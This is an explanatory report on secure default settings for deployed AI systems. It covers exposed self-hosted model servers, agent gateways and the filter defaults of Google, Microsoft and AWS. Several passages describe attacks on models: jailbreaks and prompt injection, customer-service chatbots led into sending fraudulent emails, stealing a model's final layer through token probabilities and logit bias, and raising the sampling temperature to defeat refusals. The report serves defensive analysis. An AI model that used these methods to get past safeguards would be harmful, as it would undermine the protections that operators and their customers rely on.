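# Secure default settings for deployed AI systems and defences against adversarial users

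## What is a secure default, and whom does it guard against?

A default is the setting a system uses when nobody has chosen another. In an AI system that the public or a company's staff can use, defaults determine who can reach the model, which requests it refuses, what it may do without asking, and what it records. A default is secure when it protects the people who never change it. Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009), in *Principles of Computer System Design*, advise designers to choose safe defaults because "most users won't change them".

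The idea is much older than today's AI. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* included "fail-safe defaults" among its eight design principles for computer security. A set of lecture slides, *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, summarises the principle as "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." This means listing the people who may come in and refusing everyone else, rather than listing the people who are banned and admitting everyone else. Mistakes are then easier to notice, because someone wrongly left off the permitted list will soon complain, while someone wrongly left off a banned list can go unnoticed until something is missing. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* gives the example of a store's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to enter and insiders may use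 only in an emergency.

The principle applies better to some parts of an AI system than to others. For example, a company can list the staff who may log in, but not the sentences that customers may type.

### The people on either side

The provider is the company or project that makes a model or AI software available. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the model, or builds a product on it, for others to use. The user is whoever then uses it. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, guides the training of the AI company Anthropic's Claude models and makes much the same distinction. It calls people who develop on Anthropic's platform "operators" and people who interact with the results "users".

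An adversarial user is someone who has access to an AI system, whether obtained honestly or not, and tries to make it do what its provider or operator forbids. The term covers both a fraudster with a stolen password and a bored customer who tries to get an obscene poem from a shop's AI help desk.

An adversarial user usually relies on a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse. A jailbreak is universal if it works across a whole range of forbidden requests. People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material an AI system reads, such as a web page or an attached document, and meant to turn the system against its user. The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, whereas a prompt injection can come from someone who has never had an account. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, part of the manual for its cloud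 AI service, calls jailbreaks "user prompt attacks" and prompt injections "indirect attacks".

### The 2023 rule

The nearest thing to an agreed rule on defaults is in *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with partner agencies in November 2023. Twenty-three organisations endorsed the guidelines, and CISA announced that they applied to all types of AI system, not just the most advanced models. Where settings are used, providers should "implement the most secure option as default". The agencies think it even better to make the secure setting the only option.

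NCSC and CISA justify the rule by observing that users, including companies that build somebody else's model into their own product, typically lack the visibility or expertise to judge the risks of the systems they use. The provider should therefore be responsible for what happens further down the supply chain. Where it cannot remove a risk, it should tell users what they are accepting and advise them how to use the component securely.

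The agencies also make more concrete requests. Riskier capabilities should stay off until users have had an explanation and opted in. Each part of a system should have only the access it needs (least privilege). Updates should install automatically, and customers should get good audit logs at no extra charge. An earlier guide from the same group of agencies, CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, also covers makers of AI and compares such protections to the seatbelts in every new car. None of this guidance is legally binding.

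NCSC and CISA define a provider as anyone who puts an AI system into service under their own name. By that definition, a shop with a chatbot on its website is a provider to its customers and also a user of the model it rents from another company. In the terms defined above, the shop is an operator.

### A shop's chatbot, layer by layer

For example, a shop that sells paint and cleaning products might rent a language model from a provider to run a chatbot for its customers. A program on the shop's server passes customers' questions to the model, together with standing instructions (be polite, stick to our products), and connects the model to the order database. Defaults matter at seven places between an unknown user and that database.

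The outermost setting is the network address at which the shop's program accepts connections. The safe default is to accept them only from the same machine, so that customers can reach the program only through the shop's website. If the program accepts connections from the whole internet by default, anyone who finds the address can bypass the website and any limits the shop put there.

Anyone may ask about drying times without logging in, but the system should by default require a login to view order histories or open the staff page, where the shop edits the chatbot's standing instructions. If the staff page ships without a password, a stranger can rewrite those instructions.

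Each question then goes to the model with request settings that specify which model should answer, how long the answer may be, and how many questions one visitor may send in an hour. Generous settings mostly cost the shop money. *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery*, Brejlová's report for the Czech technology site Lupa, describes how people can use simple customer-service chatbots in place of paid AI services, at the shop's expense. But some request settings directly affect safety. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, a request can name a filter configuration that replaces the operator's configuration for the product during that one call. A sensible shop sets that field on its own server and never accepts it from the customer's browser.

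Training also gives the model a default, which is how it behaves without instructions. The shop does not control this default and inherits it from the provider. If the model is badly trained, the chatbot will help with things no shop would want to be associated with. Good training reduces this problem but does not remove it, and Askell and colleagues concede that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution’s ideals".

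A filter is usually a classifier, a separate model that scores requests, answers or actions and blocks those above a threshold. Microsoft runs classifiers on both the customer's message and the model's answer, and grades each as safe, low, medium or high in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. By default, it blocks anything graded medium or high.

Any threshold produces two kinds of error: false negatives, which are harmful items let through, and false positives, which are harmless items blocked. With the same classifier, a shop can have fewer of one only by accepting more of the other. A lax filter lets abuse through under the shop's name, but a strict one can block ordinary requests. *Azure OpenAI API HTTP 400 content_filter error*, a post on Microsoft's help forum, contains one such report from a developer building a quotation system for industrial safety equipment.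 The filter rejected a routine product search, apparently over a chemical term in the product's name. A paint shop should expect the same problem. It will also get questions that no threshold sorts correctly. A customer who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix almost certainly wants to avoid an accident, but the same answer would help someone who wants to cause harm. Help like this, which serves both legitimate work and attack, is called dual use.

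Tools let the chatbot take actions such as looking up an order, sending an email or issuing a refund. The safe default is no tools until the shop adds one. In *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, Heaton (2026) argues that each action should then have a separate check. Heaton cites the security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire, who earned over $50,000 in rewards for finding flaws in customer-service chatbots. Some of these chatbots would send a fraudulent email to a third party from the company's own address. For riskier tools, the shop can add a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve one action before the system takes it. It can also run the chatbot in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits the files, network and programs the chatbot can access.

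A breach through Instagram's AI support assistant affected 20,225 people, by Meta's own count, reported in Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*. Press reports said hackers talked the chatbot into handing over accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says instead that the AI tool "functioned as intended" but separate code failed to verify that the email address a person supplied was the one on the account, so password-reset links went to strangers. If Meta is right, the system needed a working check behind the tool. Better training or stricter filters would probably not have helped, because a request for a password reset is ordinary.

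The last layer is logging. NCSC and CISA recommend that organisations log the inputs to their systems, so that they can investigate misuse, and treat the logs as sensitive data. Without logs, the shop hears about an attack from the victims and cannot tell how many there are. If every employee can read the logs, they expose customers' addresses and complaints. Even a company of Meta's size did not discover its breach until 31 May 2026, though it had begun on 17 April, Gizmodo reports.

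### Three tests of a secure default

No one can follow the 2023 rule quite to the letter, because the most secure chatbot would not answer anyone. Later in the same document, NCSC and CISA soften the wording to say that a default should be "broadly secure against common threats". A version that a shop could use has three parts.

**With a secure default, the safest workable option is on at the start.** "Workable" means that the shop can still serve its customers. In December 2025, Microsoft's documentation listed the shield against jailbreaks as on by default and the shield against prompt injection as off. The second is off for a practical reason, since it works only if the developer marks up documents in a particular way. Still, a shop that feeds suppliers' product sheets to its chatbot and changes nothing has no shield against prompt injection. The people who lost their accounts in the Instagram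 breach had likewise not turned on an available protection, two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity on top of the password. The intruders could not log in to accounts that used it.

**Leaving a secure default takes a deliberate and limited act.** CISA wants products to make customers "acutely aware" that they raise their risk when they depart from safe defaults. Manufacturers have traditionally published hardening guides, which tell customers how to make a product safe after they have bought it. Inside Privacy's *CISA Publishes International Guidance on Implementing Security by Design* explains that the agencies want manufacturers to build the hardening into the defaults instead, and to publish "loosening guides" that state the risk of each change. Each change should also be no broader than needed, so that a shop with one product name that triggers a filter does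 not end up with no filter anywhere. Microsoft lets any customer move the thresholds for the four harm categories but requires approval to turn those filters off. This is a modest form of trusted access, a scheme that gives verified customers weaker safeguards for approved work. Any customer can switch off the jailbreak shield without approval.

**When a part fails, protection stays on.** Microsoft's filter does not meet this test. If the filtering system is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering, and the only sign is an error message in the response that the operator's software has to look for. This keeps customers' products working through an outage, and for questions about paint that may be the right trade-off, but a shop that has not read the manual closely will not know it has made one. The operator could fix this with a few lines of code that withhold any answer that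 arrives without a filter result, but the agencies wanted to relieve operators of that work. Meta's reset tool failed in a similar way, because it sent the link even though the system had not verified the address.

### Override and circumvention

A default that passes all three tests can still fail in two ways. In an override, a legitimate operator or user turns the default off or loosens it, as when the shop's manager lowers the filter because it keeps blocking paint stripper. In a circumvention, an adversary defeats a default that is still on, as when a customer uses a jailbreak to get past the filter. If a thief steals the manager's password and turns the filter down, that is a circumvention, because the thief is not a legitimate operator and the default they defeated was the login.

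Evidence about secure defaults is of very little use in judging defences against adversarial users, and vice versa, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 100 shops use the same chatbot, and ten have turned its filter off. A forbidden request succeeds 2% of the time where the filter is on and 60% of the time where it is off. An attacker who picks shops at random succeeds in 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 60% = 7.8% of attempts. If the provider's engineers halve the filter's failure rate to 1%, the attacker's success rate falls only to 6.9%. If instead five of the ten shops switch the filter back on, it falls to 4.9%. An attacker who seeks out the unprotected shops succeeds 60% of the time in all of these cases.

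A laboratory test of the original filter would have correctly measured 2%, but anyone who took that figure for the risk across all 100 shops would be badly misled. A survey of the shops' settings could show that 90% of them keep the filter on, but not whether the filter stops anybody. The relative risk of a protection being switched off or circumvented also varies by layer. A shop cannot switch off the training of a model it rents, so circumvention is almost the only worry there. A program that accepts connections only from its own machine is more likely to lose that protection because a hurried employee changes the setting than because a clever attacker gets around it.

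The two failures affect each other through false positives. When a provider tightens its filter to stop more jailbreaks, the filter also blocks more product searches, and operators whose searches fail look for the setting that controls it. The developer with the safety equipment first asked in the forum post whether there was a supported way to adjust the filter's sensitivity.

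## Who can reach a self-hosted model when the operator configures nothing?

The outermost layer of the paint shop's chatbot was the network address at which its program accepted connections. That layer matters most to operators who run a model themselves instead of renting one. They download the model onto their own computer or a rented server and use free software, such as Ollama, to pass requests to it. Two defaults in that software determine who else can send requests: the addresses at which it accepts connections and whether it requires a login.

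A program that binds to an address accepts the connections that arrive there. The address 127.0.0.1, called loopback or localhost, exists only inside the machine, so a program bound to it accepts connections only from programs on the same computer. A program bound to 0.0.0.0 accepts connections from every network the machine is on. A home router normally blocks connections from outside, so a program bound to 0.0.0.0 on a home laptop is open only to devices on the home network. But a rented server often has a public internet address and nothing blocking outside connections, so the same setting lets anyone on the internet connect.

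Authentication checks who is sending a request, usually by a password or an API key (a secret string that a program attaches to each request). A program with no login is fairly safe if it listens only on loopback, and a program with a good login can be exposed to the internet. A program with neither protection is at risk.

### One setting away from the internet

According to Ollama's documentation, the program binds to 127.0.0.1 on port 11434 by default and requires no authentication for local access. If someone installs Ollama in the ordinary way and configures nothing, only their own machine can reach the model, and it needs no login to do so.

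An ordinary Ollama install is not public and does not listen on all network interfaces by default, according to Ollama's documentation and two studies of exposed servers, SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* and Hammouchi and Lenzini's *InferD* (2026). Two other sources get this wrong. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes Ollama as public by default, and Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), a warning about a flaw in the software, states that it listens on all interfaces.

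The confusion probably comes from Docker, a tool that packages a program and everything it needs in a sealed environment called a container. Wiz's *Probllama*, published in June 2024, explains that the default Linux install binds to localhost, while the official Docker image listens on 0.0.0.0. The image does this because localhost inside a container means the container itself, so nothing outside it, including the computer it runs on, could reach a program bound there.

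When a model runs in a container, who can reach it depends on how the operator connects the container's port to the host computer. The start command in Ollama's documentation connects the port on every address the host has. A tutorial by the hosting company centron puts 127.0.0.1 in front of the port number in the same command, so that only the host can reach the model. An operator who pastes Ollama's version into a cloud server without changing any settings may end up with a public model that has no login. A firewall does not always help, because container software changes the host's firewall rules directly, as Hammouchi and Lenzini point out, and can bypass rules that the operator set at a higher level.

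Outside Docker, Ollama is not exposed by default, but an operator can expose it by setting the OLLAMA_HOST variable to 0.0.0.0. Ollama's documentation uses this setting as its example when explaining how to set variables on Mac and Linux. The same page explains how to use tunnelling services, which give a local program a public web address. A tunnel leaves the binding at 127.0.0.1, so checking the binding will not reveal the exposure. Hammouchi and Lenzini call exposure the "recommended" way to deploy Ollama for several users. This slightly overstates the documentation, which only explains how to do it, but the instructions include no warning about the missing login.

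The ordinary install is safe by default, but changing that default opens access far too widely. Someone who wants to use the model from a laptop in the next room will probably enter the same value as someone who wants to serve the entire internet.

Users have been asking for a built-in login since October 2023. *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed*, by LeakIX, a service that scans the internet for open servers, describes how Ollama responded. In September 2024 a contributor submitted working code, but Ollama's founder turned it down and suggested a proxy, a separate program that receives requests first and can require a password. In January 2025 a collaborator closed another request on the grounds that Ollama is an engine for running models and that other projects can supply the rest. This reasoning has some merit, because organisations use many different login systems and a person running a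 model on their own laptop needs none of them. But the sample proxy configuration in Ollama's documentation forwards every request without requiring a password.

LeakIX found 12,269 Ollama servers with no authentication. The count leaves out operators who set up a proxy, so it does not prove LeakIX's claim that nobody does. LeakIX's argument from precedent is better. The databases Redis, MongoDB and Elasticsearch all once shipped without a login, on the assumption that people would use them on trusted networks. In January 2017 attackers wiped more than 27,000 MongoDB databases and held them for ransom. All three projects eventually changed their defaults. Redis's solution would suit Ollama well. Since 2016 Redis has had a "protected mode" that refuses outside connections unless the operator explicitly configures them, and it does not affect people who connect only over loopback.

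### Do defaults explain which servers answer strangers?

In April 2025, Hou and colleagues used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to look for 15 frameworks for running models or building products on them, including Ollama. They identified each framework by a fingerprint, such as its usual port, the title of its web page or a phrase in its reply. They found 320,102 services.

They then took a sample from each framework, large enough for a margin of error of five percentage points at 95% confidence, and sent requests without logging in. The requests went to addresses listed in each framework's own documentation. Two frameworks had no standard interface to test. Among the other 13, the results varied enormously:

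| Framework | What it is | Responded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llamafile | A model and the program to run it, in one file | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Ollama | A program for running models locally | 309 of 384 | 80% |
| Jupyter Notebook | A programming environment | 53 of 379 | 14% |
| vLLM | A fast engine for serving many requests | 10 of 362 | 3% |
| Open WebUI | A chat page, often used with Ollama | 2 of 381 | 0.5% |

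Hou and colleagues take the high rates as a sign of permissive defaults and the low ones as a sign of more defensive configurations. They are right about Ollama's missing login, which Ollama's documentation confirms. But there is only weak support for the claim that defaults explain the gap between frameworks.

The frameworks serve different purposes. Open WebUI is a chat interface for people, and it may have no API endpoint at the address a program tries, as Hou and colleagues acknowledge. A request may fail because the server requires a login, but also because the address doesn't exist or the server is broken or switched off. Only a refusal is evidence of a login requirement, and the response rates do not separate refusals from other failures.

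The fingerprints probably distort the comparison even more. One sign of an Ollama server is the phrase "Ollama is running", which it sends to anyone who connects. A server behind a password-protected proxy would normally not send that phrase, so it would never enter the sample. Open WebUI's fingerprint is the title of its web page, which visitors can see even when everything else requires a login. The Ollama sample therefore consists largely of servers that had already responded to a connection without a login, so it is unsurprising that 80% of them did so again.

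Some of the entries may not be model servers. Hou and colleagues found 6,206 services under one web domain on two internet addresses. The crowded domains mostly appeared to run ComfyUI, Jan and vLLM. They interpret this as mass copying of ready-made installations, but the services could also be decoys, or pages that happen to match many fingerprints, and those would fail the test whatever vLLM's defaults are.

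The survey's results for ComfyUI, a program for generating images, are better evidence of overrides. Of the ComfyUI servers that show strangers a status report, 41% were open to the public without a login because of a start-up option that makes the program listen on 0.0.0.0. Somebody had either chosen that exposure or copied a command from somebody who had.

### How many Ollama servers are exposed?

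Published counts range from about 1,100 to about 300,000. Besides the studies above, they come from Cisco, Censys (*Ollama Drama*, 2025) and the security blogger insecurestack (*EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, 2026).

| Date | Count | Source | What was counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 155,423 | Hou and colleagues | Services listed by FOFA |
| September 2025 | 1,139 | Cisco | Servers listed by Shodan, a similar search engine |
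| September 2025 | 21,100, or 10,600 without likely decoys | Censys | Machines visible on one day |
| Over 293 days | 175,108, of which about 23,000 persistent | SentinelLABS | Every machine seen at least once |
| February 2026 | 12,269 | LeakIX | Servers with no authentication |
| April 2026 | Over 25,000 | insecurestack | Servers listed by Shodan |
| May 2026 | About 300,000 | Cyera | No method given |

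Much of the spread comes from comparing snapshots with running totals. Suppose 20,000 servers are reachable on any given day, and every day 500 of them disappear and 500 new ones appear. A single scan finds 20,000 servers, while a running total of every server found in daily scans over 293 days reaches 20,000 + 292 × 500 = 166,000.

Those numbers are invented, but SentinelLABS, which worked with Censys, found much the same pattern. It saw 36% of its 175,108 machines exactly once. Only 13%, the persistent core of about 23,000, appeared in more than 100 observations. That core is close in size to the 21,100 machines Censys saw in a day. The total may count some machines several times, because 56% were on networks that typically serve homes, where internet providers often reassign addresses.

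Cisco's and Censys's counts differ by a factor of nearly 19, and time cannot explain the difference because both date from September 2025. Cisco relied on servers Shodan had already listed and searched mainly on the usual port. Censys scans all 65,535 ports and found over a quarter of its Ollama servers on unusual ones. The difference in ports explains only a small part of the gap, and most of the rest probably comes from how much Shodan had indexed.

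Better indexing may well explain nearly all of the reported 22-fold rise in exposure. insecurestack argues that it cannot, comparing Shodan's count of 25,000 in April 2026 with Cisco's 1,139. But the April count is less than a fifth higher than the Censys snapshot. The two Shodan searches also differed slightly. Cisco describes looking for the word "Ollama" on a particular port, while insecurestack used Shodan's own product label.

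Honeypots also inflate the counts. These are fake servers that security researchers set up to attract attackers and record what they do. Over half of the machines in the Censys snapshot were in a single Amazon network, and more than 70% of Amazon's machines ran at least 49 different services, which is very unusual for a server. No machine at the hosting company Hetzner ran more than 26. When Censys dropped every machine with over 45 services, the count fell by half.

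Cisco may have had the same problem without noticing. It reports that many of the Ollama servers it found identified themselves as Uvicorn, a web server for Python programs, and it adopted this as an extra fingerprint. But Ollama is written in Go. Some of these could be real Ollama servers behind a Python program, but the fake Ollama server that Hammouchi and Lenzini built as a honeypot also runs on Uvicorn.

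The figure of 155,423 is harder to explain. Out-of-date listings cannot be the main reason, because 80% of the sample responded. Decoys would also respond, and may account for some of it. Hou and colleagues also report only about 32,000 unencrypted services on Ollama's usual port. Ollama does not encrypt its connections by default, so that count is hard to reconcile with 155,423 Ollama servers. Cyera's advisory gives no evidence for the figure of 300,000, which is twelve times the number Shodan listed a month earlier.

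In late 2025 and early 2026, strangers could probably reach between 10,000 and 25,000 Ollama servers on a given day. Far fewer would answer a question. Censys sent two harmless prompts to the 10,600 machines it found and got a reply from about 1,500. Cisco found live models on 214 of the 1,139 servers it identified. Hou and colleagues had a much higher success rate, with 220 of 384 servers responding to a request for text.

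A server with no working model is still worth protecting, because Ollama's interface also lets visitors install models, delete them, and create new ones with their own standing instructions. Insecurestack confirmed on a private server that deletion requires no login. If the paint shop ran its chatbot this way, a stranger could delete the model or fill the shop's disk with others.

### OpenClaw

An open port on an AI agent can give a stranger access to files and accounts as well as to a model. OpenClaw is a free agent that runs on its user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Peter Steinberger released it under another name in November 2025, and it became very popular at the end of January 2026. OpenClaw's gateway accepts connections.

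According to OpenClaw's *Security* documentation page, the gateway now binds to loopback on an ordinary install. Container images are a deliberate exception, for the same reason as with Ollama, and OpenClaw tells operators to use authentication with them. It also gives operators more help than Ollama does, by supplying a command that audits an installation's settings.

The default in January 2026 is less clear. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, write that the gateway binds to 0.0.0.0 "in many deployment configurations". That could describe an unsafe default, but it could equally describe container images or operators' own overrides. OpenClaw's page gives the current settings but not the date they took effect, so it is still unclear whether the project's default or users' own choices exposed early users.

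Li and colleagues report that later releases hardened the gateway's authentication and its handling of local connections. One flaw in that handling let a malicious web page reach a gateway bound to loopback through the visitor's own browser, which runs on the same machine. Binding to loopback blocks connections from other computers, but not requests from hostile content loaded on the user's own computer. By default, Ollama partly defends against this by accepting cross-site browser requests only from pages on local addresses.

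Li and colleagues cite press reports that about 500,000 OpenClaw installations were reachable from the internet by late March 2026. More than 30,000 of them reportedly had serious security risks, and attackers could have taken over more than 15,000 through known flaws. The 500,000 figure is as doubtful as the large Ollama counts because it could be a running total. The smaller figures are more useful because an installation can be reachable from the internet and still require a login.

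Nobody seems to have published a comparable count since, so there is no good evidence on whether the changes reduced exposure. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* collected Reddit posts by OpenClaw users from January to July 2026 and found 162 that described concrete security concerns, including exposed gateways. These posts show that people kept running into the problem, but not how common it was.

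### What strangers do with an open server

Most visitors to an exposed server look briefly and leave. Hammouchi and Lenzini ran their honeypot, InferD, for eight weeks between May and July 2026. It imitates Ollama, vLLM and a dozen other AI services, but it replies with prepared answers and never runs a model or anything a visitor sends. The first visitors arrived within hours, although nobody had advertised the server. It received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses, and 71% of those addresses sent a single request. Nearly two thirds of the requests were for the front page or the list of models. Many visitors were well-known scanning services, the kind of company that produces counts like the ones above.

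A few visitors were much more dangerous. Three addresses sent 601 requests to the honeypot's imitation of LiteLLM, a program that forwards requests to many companies' models and so tends to hold keys to paid accounts. Each request carried a program designed to search the machine for passwords and keys, including those for OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud. A second version appeared three days later and searched more places, so somebody was probably still developing it.

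Hammouchi and Lenzini stress that one server observed for eight weeks cannot represent the internet. Their server is also poorly suited to measuring the theft of computing power, because a thief who wants free answers from a model will soon notice that the prepared replies make no sense and go elsewhere. SentinelLABS argues that exposed servers would suit spammers and fraudsters, who could generate text at the owner's expense without any provider's abuse team seeing it. That is plausible, but its scans measured only what the servers could do, so they don't show whether criminals used them this way.

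The evidence of attacks is firmer for Ray, software that spreads AI work across many machines. Its control panel has no login by design, because its makers assume that a firewall will protect it. Hammouchi and Lenzini describe a campaign in which attackers exploited panels that had no firewall. The security company Oligo reported the campaign in 2024 and named it ShadowRay.

The absence of a login also makes other flaws in the software more serious. The flaw Wiz found in 2024 let anyone who could reach an Ollama server take control of it, most easily in Docker, where Ollama ran with full administrator rights. The one Cyera reported in 2026 could leak users' conversations and secret keys from the server's memory. Neither attack needed a password. A login would have kept most strangers from reaching the flaws, although, as LeakIX concedes, it would not have removed them.

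Ollama's developers wrote a fix for the 2024 flaw about four hours after Wiz reported it, and released it three days later. Nearly two years later, roughly 1,000 of the 12,269 servers that LeakIX found were still running vulnerable versions. One reason may be that Ollama downloads updates by default on Macs and Windows computers, but on Linux, the usual system for rented servers, the operator has to run the installation script again.

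## Which request settings and model features should be restricted by default?

An operator who rents a model from a provider sends a set of options with every request. Some control how strictly the provider filters the conversation, while others reveal how the model chose its words or push it towards particular ones. A lax filter mostly hurts operators who never looked at the setting, and their customers. Someone typing into a shop's chatbot cannot normally change the other options, so lax access to them mostly helps adversarial users who have opened a developer account.

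### Google's filters: from medium to off

Google lets developers adjust the filters on its Gemini models in each request. *Safety settings*, part of Google's developer manual, lists five categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and jailbreaks. For each category, developers can block anything with a low, medium or high probability of being harmful ("block most"), block only medium and high ("block some"), block only high ("block few") or turn the filter off ("off").

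Developers cannot turn off some protections. Google always blocks content that endangers children. According to *Understand and configure safety settings*, Google's guide for app developers, Gemini's permanent protections also cover cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, and a fixed filter blocks answers that risk exposing sensitive personal data such as national ID numbers.

The adjustable filters used to be on by default. An older edition of Google's *Safety settings* lists the defaults for PaLM, the model family before Gemini, as "block some" for sexual, violent, dangerous and medical content and "block most" for derogatory and toxic content. Gemini's filters also started at medium.

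That changed on 24 September 2024, when Google released two new versions of Gemini 1.5. Google's changelog records the release but not the change to the filters. In *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits*, published the same day, Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024) wrote that the filters would stay off unless a developer turned them on, which would let each developer choose the settings that fit their product.

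This reason is weak because developers could already choose their own configuration when the default was medium. The change affected only those who didn't choose one.

Google now gives a better reason for leaving the extra filters off by default, which is that its models are safe enough without them. If training already makes a model refuse nearly everything it should, a filter will catch little and still produce false positives. But *Safety and content filters*, Google's equivalent page for cloud customers, warns that Gemini models can still generate harmful responses, "especially when they're explicitly prompted", and adversarial users do prompt them this way. The argument is weakest for the jailbreak filter, which is also off by default, because jailbreaks are prompts that get past the model's training.

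Operators may also not know that the filters are off. Google's cloud page gives "off" as the default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, but its request template still labels medium as the default. In an earlier Google page for developers, one paragraph gave medium as the default and another gave "block none" for newer stable models. A shop owner using one of those models who read only the first paragraph would have wrongly believed that a filter was in place.

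"Block none" and "off" both let everything through, but only "block none" returns the classifier's scores, which the operator can log or use in its own rules. On Google Cloud, "block none" is restricted to some customers, while "off" is open to everyone and is the default. This seems backwards, since Google could block nothing by default and still show operators what a filter would have blocked.

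### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft, by contrast, turns on the medium threshold and jailbreak shield described earlier by default for every OpenAI model on its platform except Whisper, which transcribes speech. It also checks answers for copyrighted text and code.

Default filters can burden people with legitimate but alarming material. Müller (2025), in a post on Microsoft's help forum, described a tool for transcribing psychiatric sessions. The filter kept blocking passages that clinicians are obliged to record. Müller had already asked for an exception, and support staff had forwarded the request, but there was no visible result. A Microsoft moderator replying to Rehman (2025) in another thread acknowledged that the medium default sometimes blocks legitimate input and explained how to create a custom filter for one product. Limiting an override this way is good practice because it doesn't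 change the settings of the operator's other products.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out models through a service called Bedrock, whose filters belong to a "guardrail". The developer creates the guardrail and attaches it to a request or an agent, as AWS's *Use cases for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes, so a developer who does nothing gets no guardrail. When a developer creates one, the console's suggested settings are medium strength for five categories of harm and high strength for attacks on the prompt, according to Turbot's *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings*, documentation for a third-party tool that manages cloud accounts.

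| Platform | Harm filters if the developer does nothing | Jailbreak filter if the developer does nothing | What the grades measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini API) | Off | Off | Probability that the content is harmful |
| Microsoft (Azure OpenAI) | Block medium and high | On | Severity of the harm |
| AWS (Bedrock) | None | None | The classifier's confidence that the content is harmful |

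The three companies' manuals describe settings but not results, so this comparison cannot show which company's customers see less harmful content. A well-trained model with no filter could easily produce less of it than a badly trained model with one.

The grades are also not interchangeable. Google illustrates the difference between probability and severity with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". A classifier may be surer that the first is violent, although many people would find the second worse. In Google's settings, blocking "low and above" is the strictest choice, whereas AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* uses "low" for the weakest active filter, which blocks only content that the classifier is highly confident is harmful. A developer who moved a product from Google to Amazon and kept the word "low" would switch from the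 strictest setting to the weakest active one.

Since April 2026, a company's administrators have been able to override Amazon's lax default for their own staff. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) describes how an organisation can enforce one guardrail on every model request from its accounts. Individual teams can add their own filters, and the system applies them all together. This covers requests where a developer forgets to attach a guardrail, but only if someone at the company has turned the feature on.

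Microsoft's default is the best of the three for a public-facing product. The old argument for fail-safe defaults applies because customers complain when a filter blocks too much, but a missing filter may go unnoticed.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Some providers let developers see the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Some also offer a "logit bias", which raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens. Developers can use the probabilities to estimate roughly how confident the model is, and a bias to stop it from using a particular word.

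*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used the two settings together to extract the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. For under $200, the researchers also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, a much more capable model. Width is the number of values a model uses internally to represent each token, and it often correlates with the model's total size. They estimated that extracting the whole final layer of gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000. OpenAI had approved the work in advance, and the researchers deleted what they extracted.

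This mainly harms the provider, which loses a trade secret. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing one layer and no obvious way to recover the other layers, though they thought the knowledge might help with later attacks.

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggest refusing any request that uses both settings at once. They found the attack ten times cheaper with both, so this restriction would raise the cost from $2,000 to about $20,000, which a rival company could still afford. Their other suggestions harm honest users more. Adding noise to the scores makes them less useful, and limiting how often anyone can apply a bias to the same prompt requires the provider to pool records of all users' queries, which is bad for privacy.

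Allowing each setting on its own but not both in the same request seems a good default, since few developers are likely to need the combination. However, some users could still get the information, because Carlini and colleagues point out that other settings, including temperature, could leak the same scores over a series of queries.

### Temperature and other sampling controls

Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. If a token has score *z* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*). At a low temperature the model chooses the highest-scoring token nearly every time, and raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable. Two related settings, top-p and top-k, limit the choice to the most likely tokens.

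Temperature affects safety because a model samples the tokens of a refusal as it does any others. Suppose that a model faced with a forbidden request has only two ways to begin its answer, and at temperature 1 it begins a refusal 99% of the time and a helpful answer 1% of the time. Doubling the temperature changes the odds of a refusal from 99 to 1 to their square root, about 10 to 1, so the model begins a helpful answer about 9% of the time. An attacker who tries 20 times has an 18% chance of at least one success at temperature 1 and an 85% chance at temperature 2. The real danger is somewhat smaller, because a high temperature also makes the rest of the answer less coherent.

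Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, demonstrated the effect on 11 models that anyone could download. By varying how the models sampled their answers, they raised the success rate of harmful requests from as low as 0% to more than 95%. They tried many settings for each request and kept the most harmful answer, so the 95% figure measures an attacker's success after many attempts, not the failure rate at any one setting. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) examined refusals that change with the temperature or with the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during sampling.

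Providers could not have prevented this by restricting their interfaces, because anyone who runs a downloaded model controls every setting. Huang and colleagues proposed training models to refuse under many different sampling settings, which would protect both downloaded and rented models.

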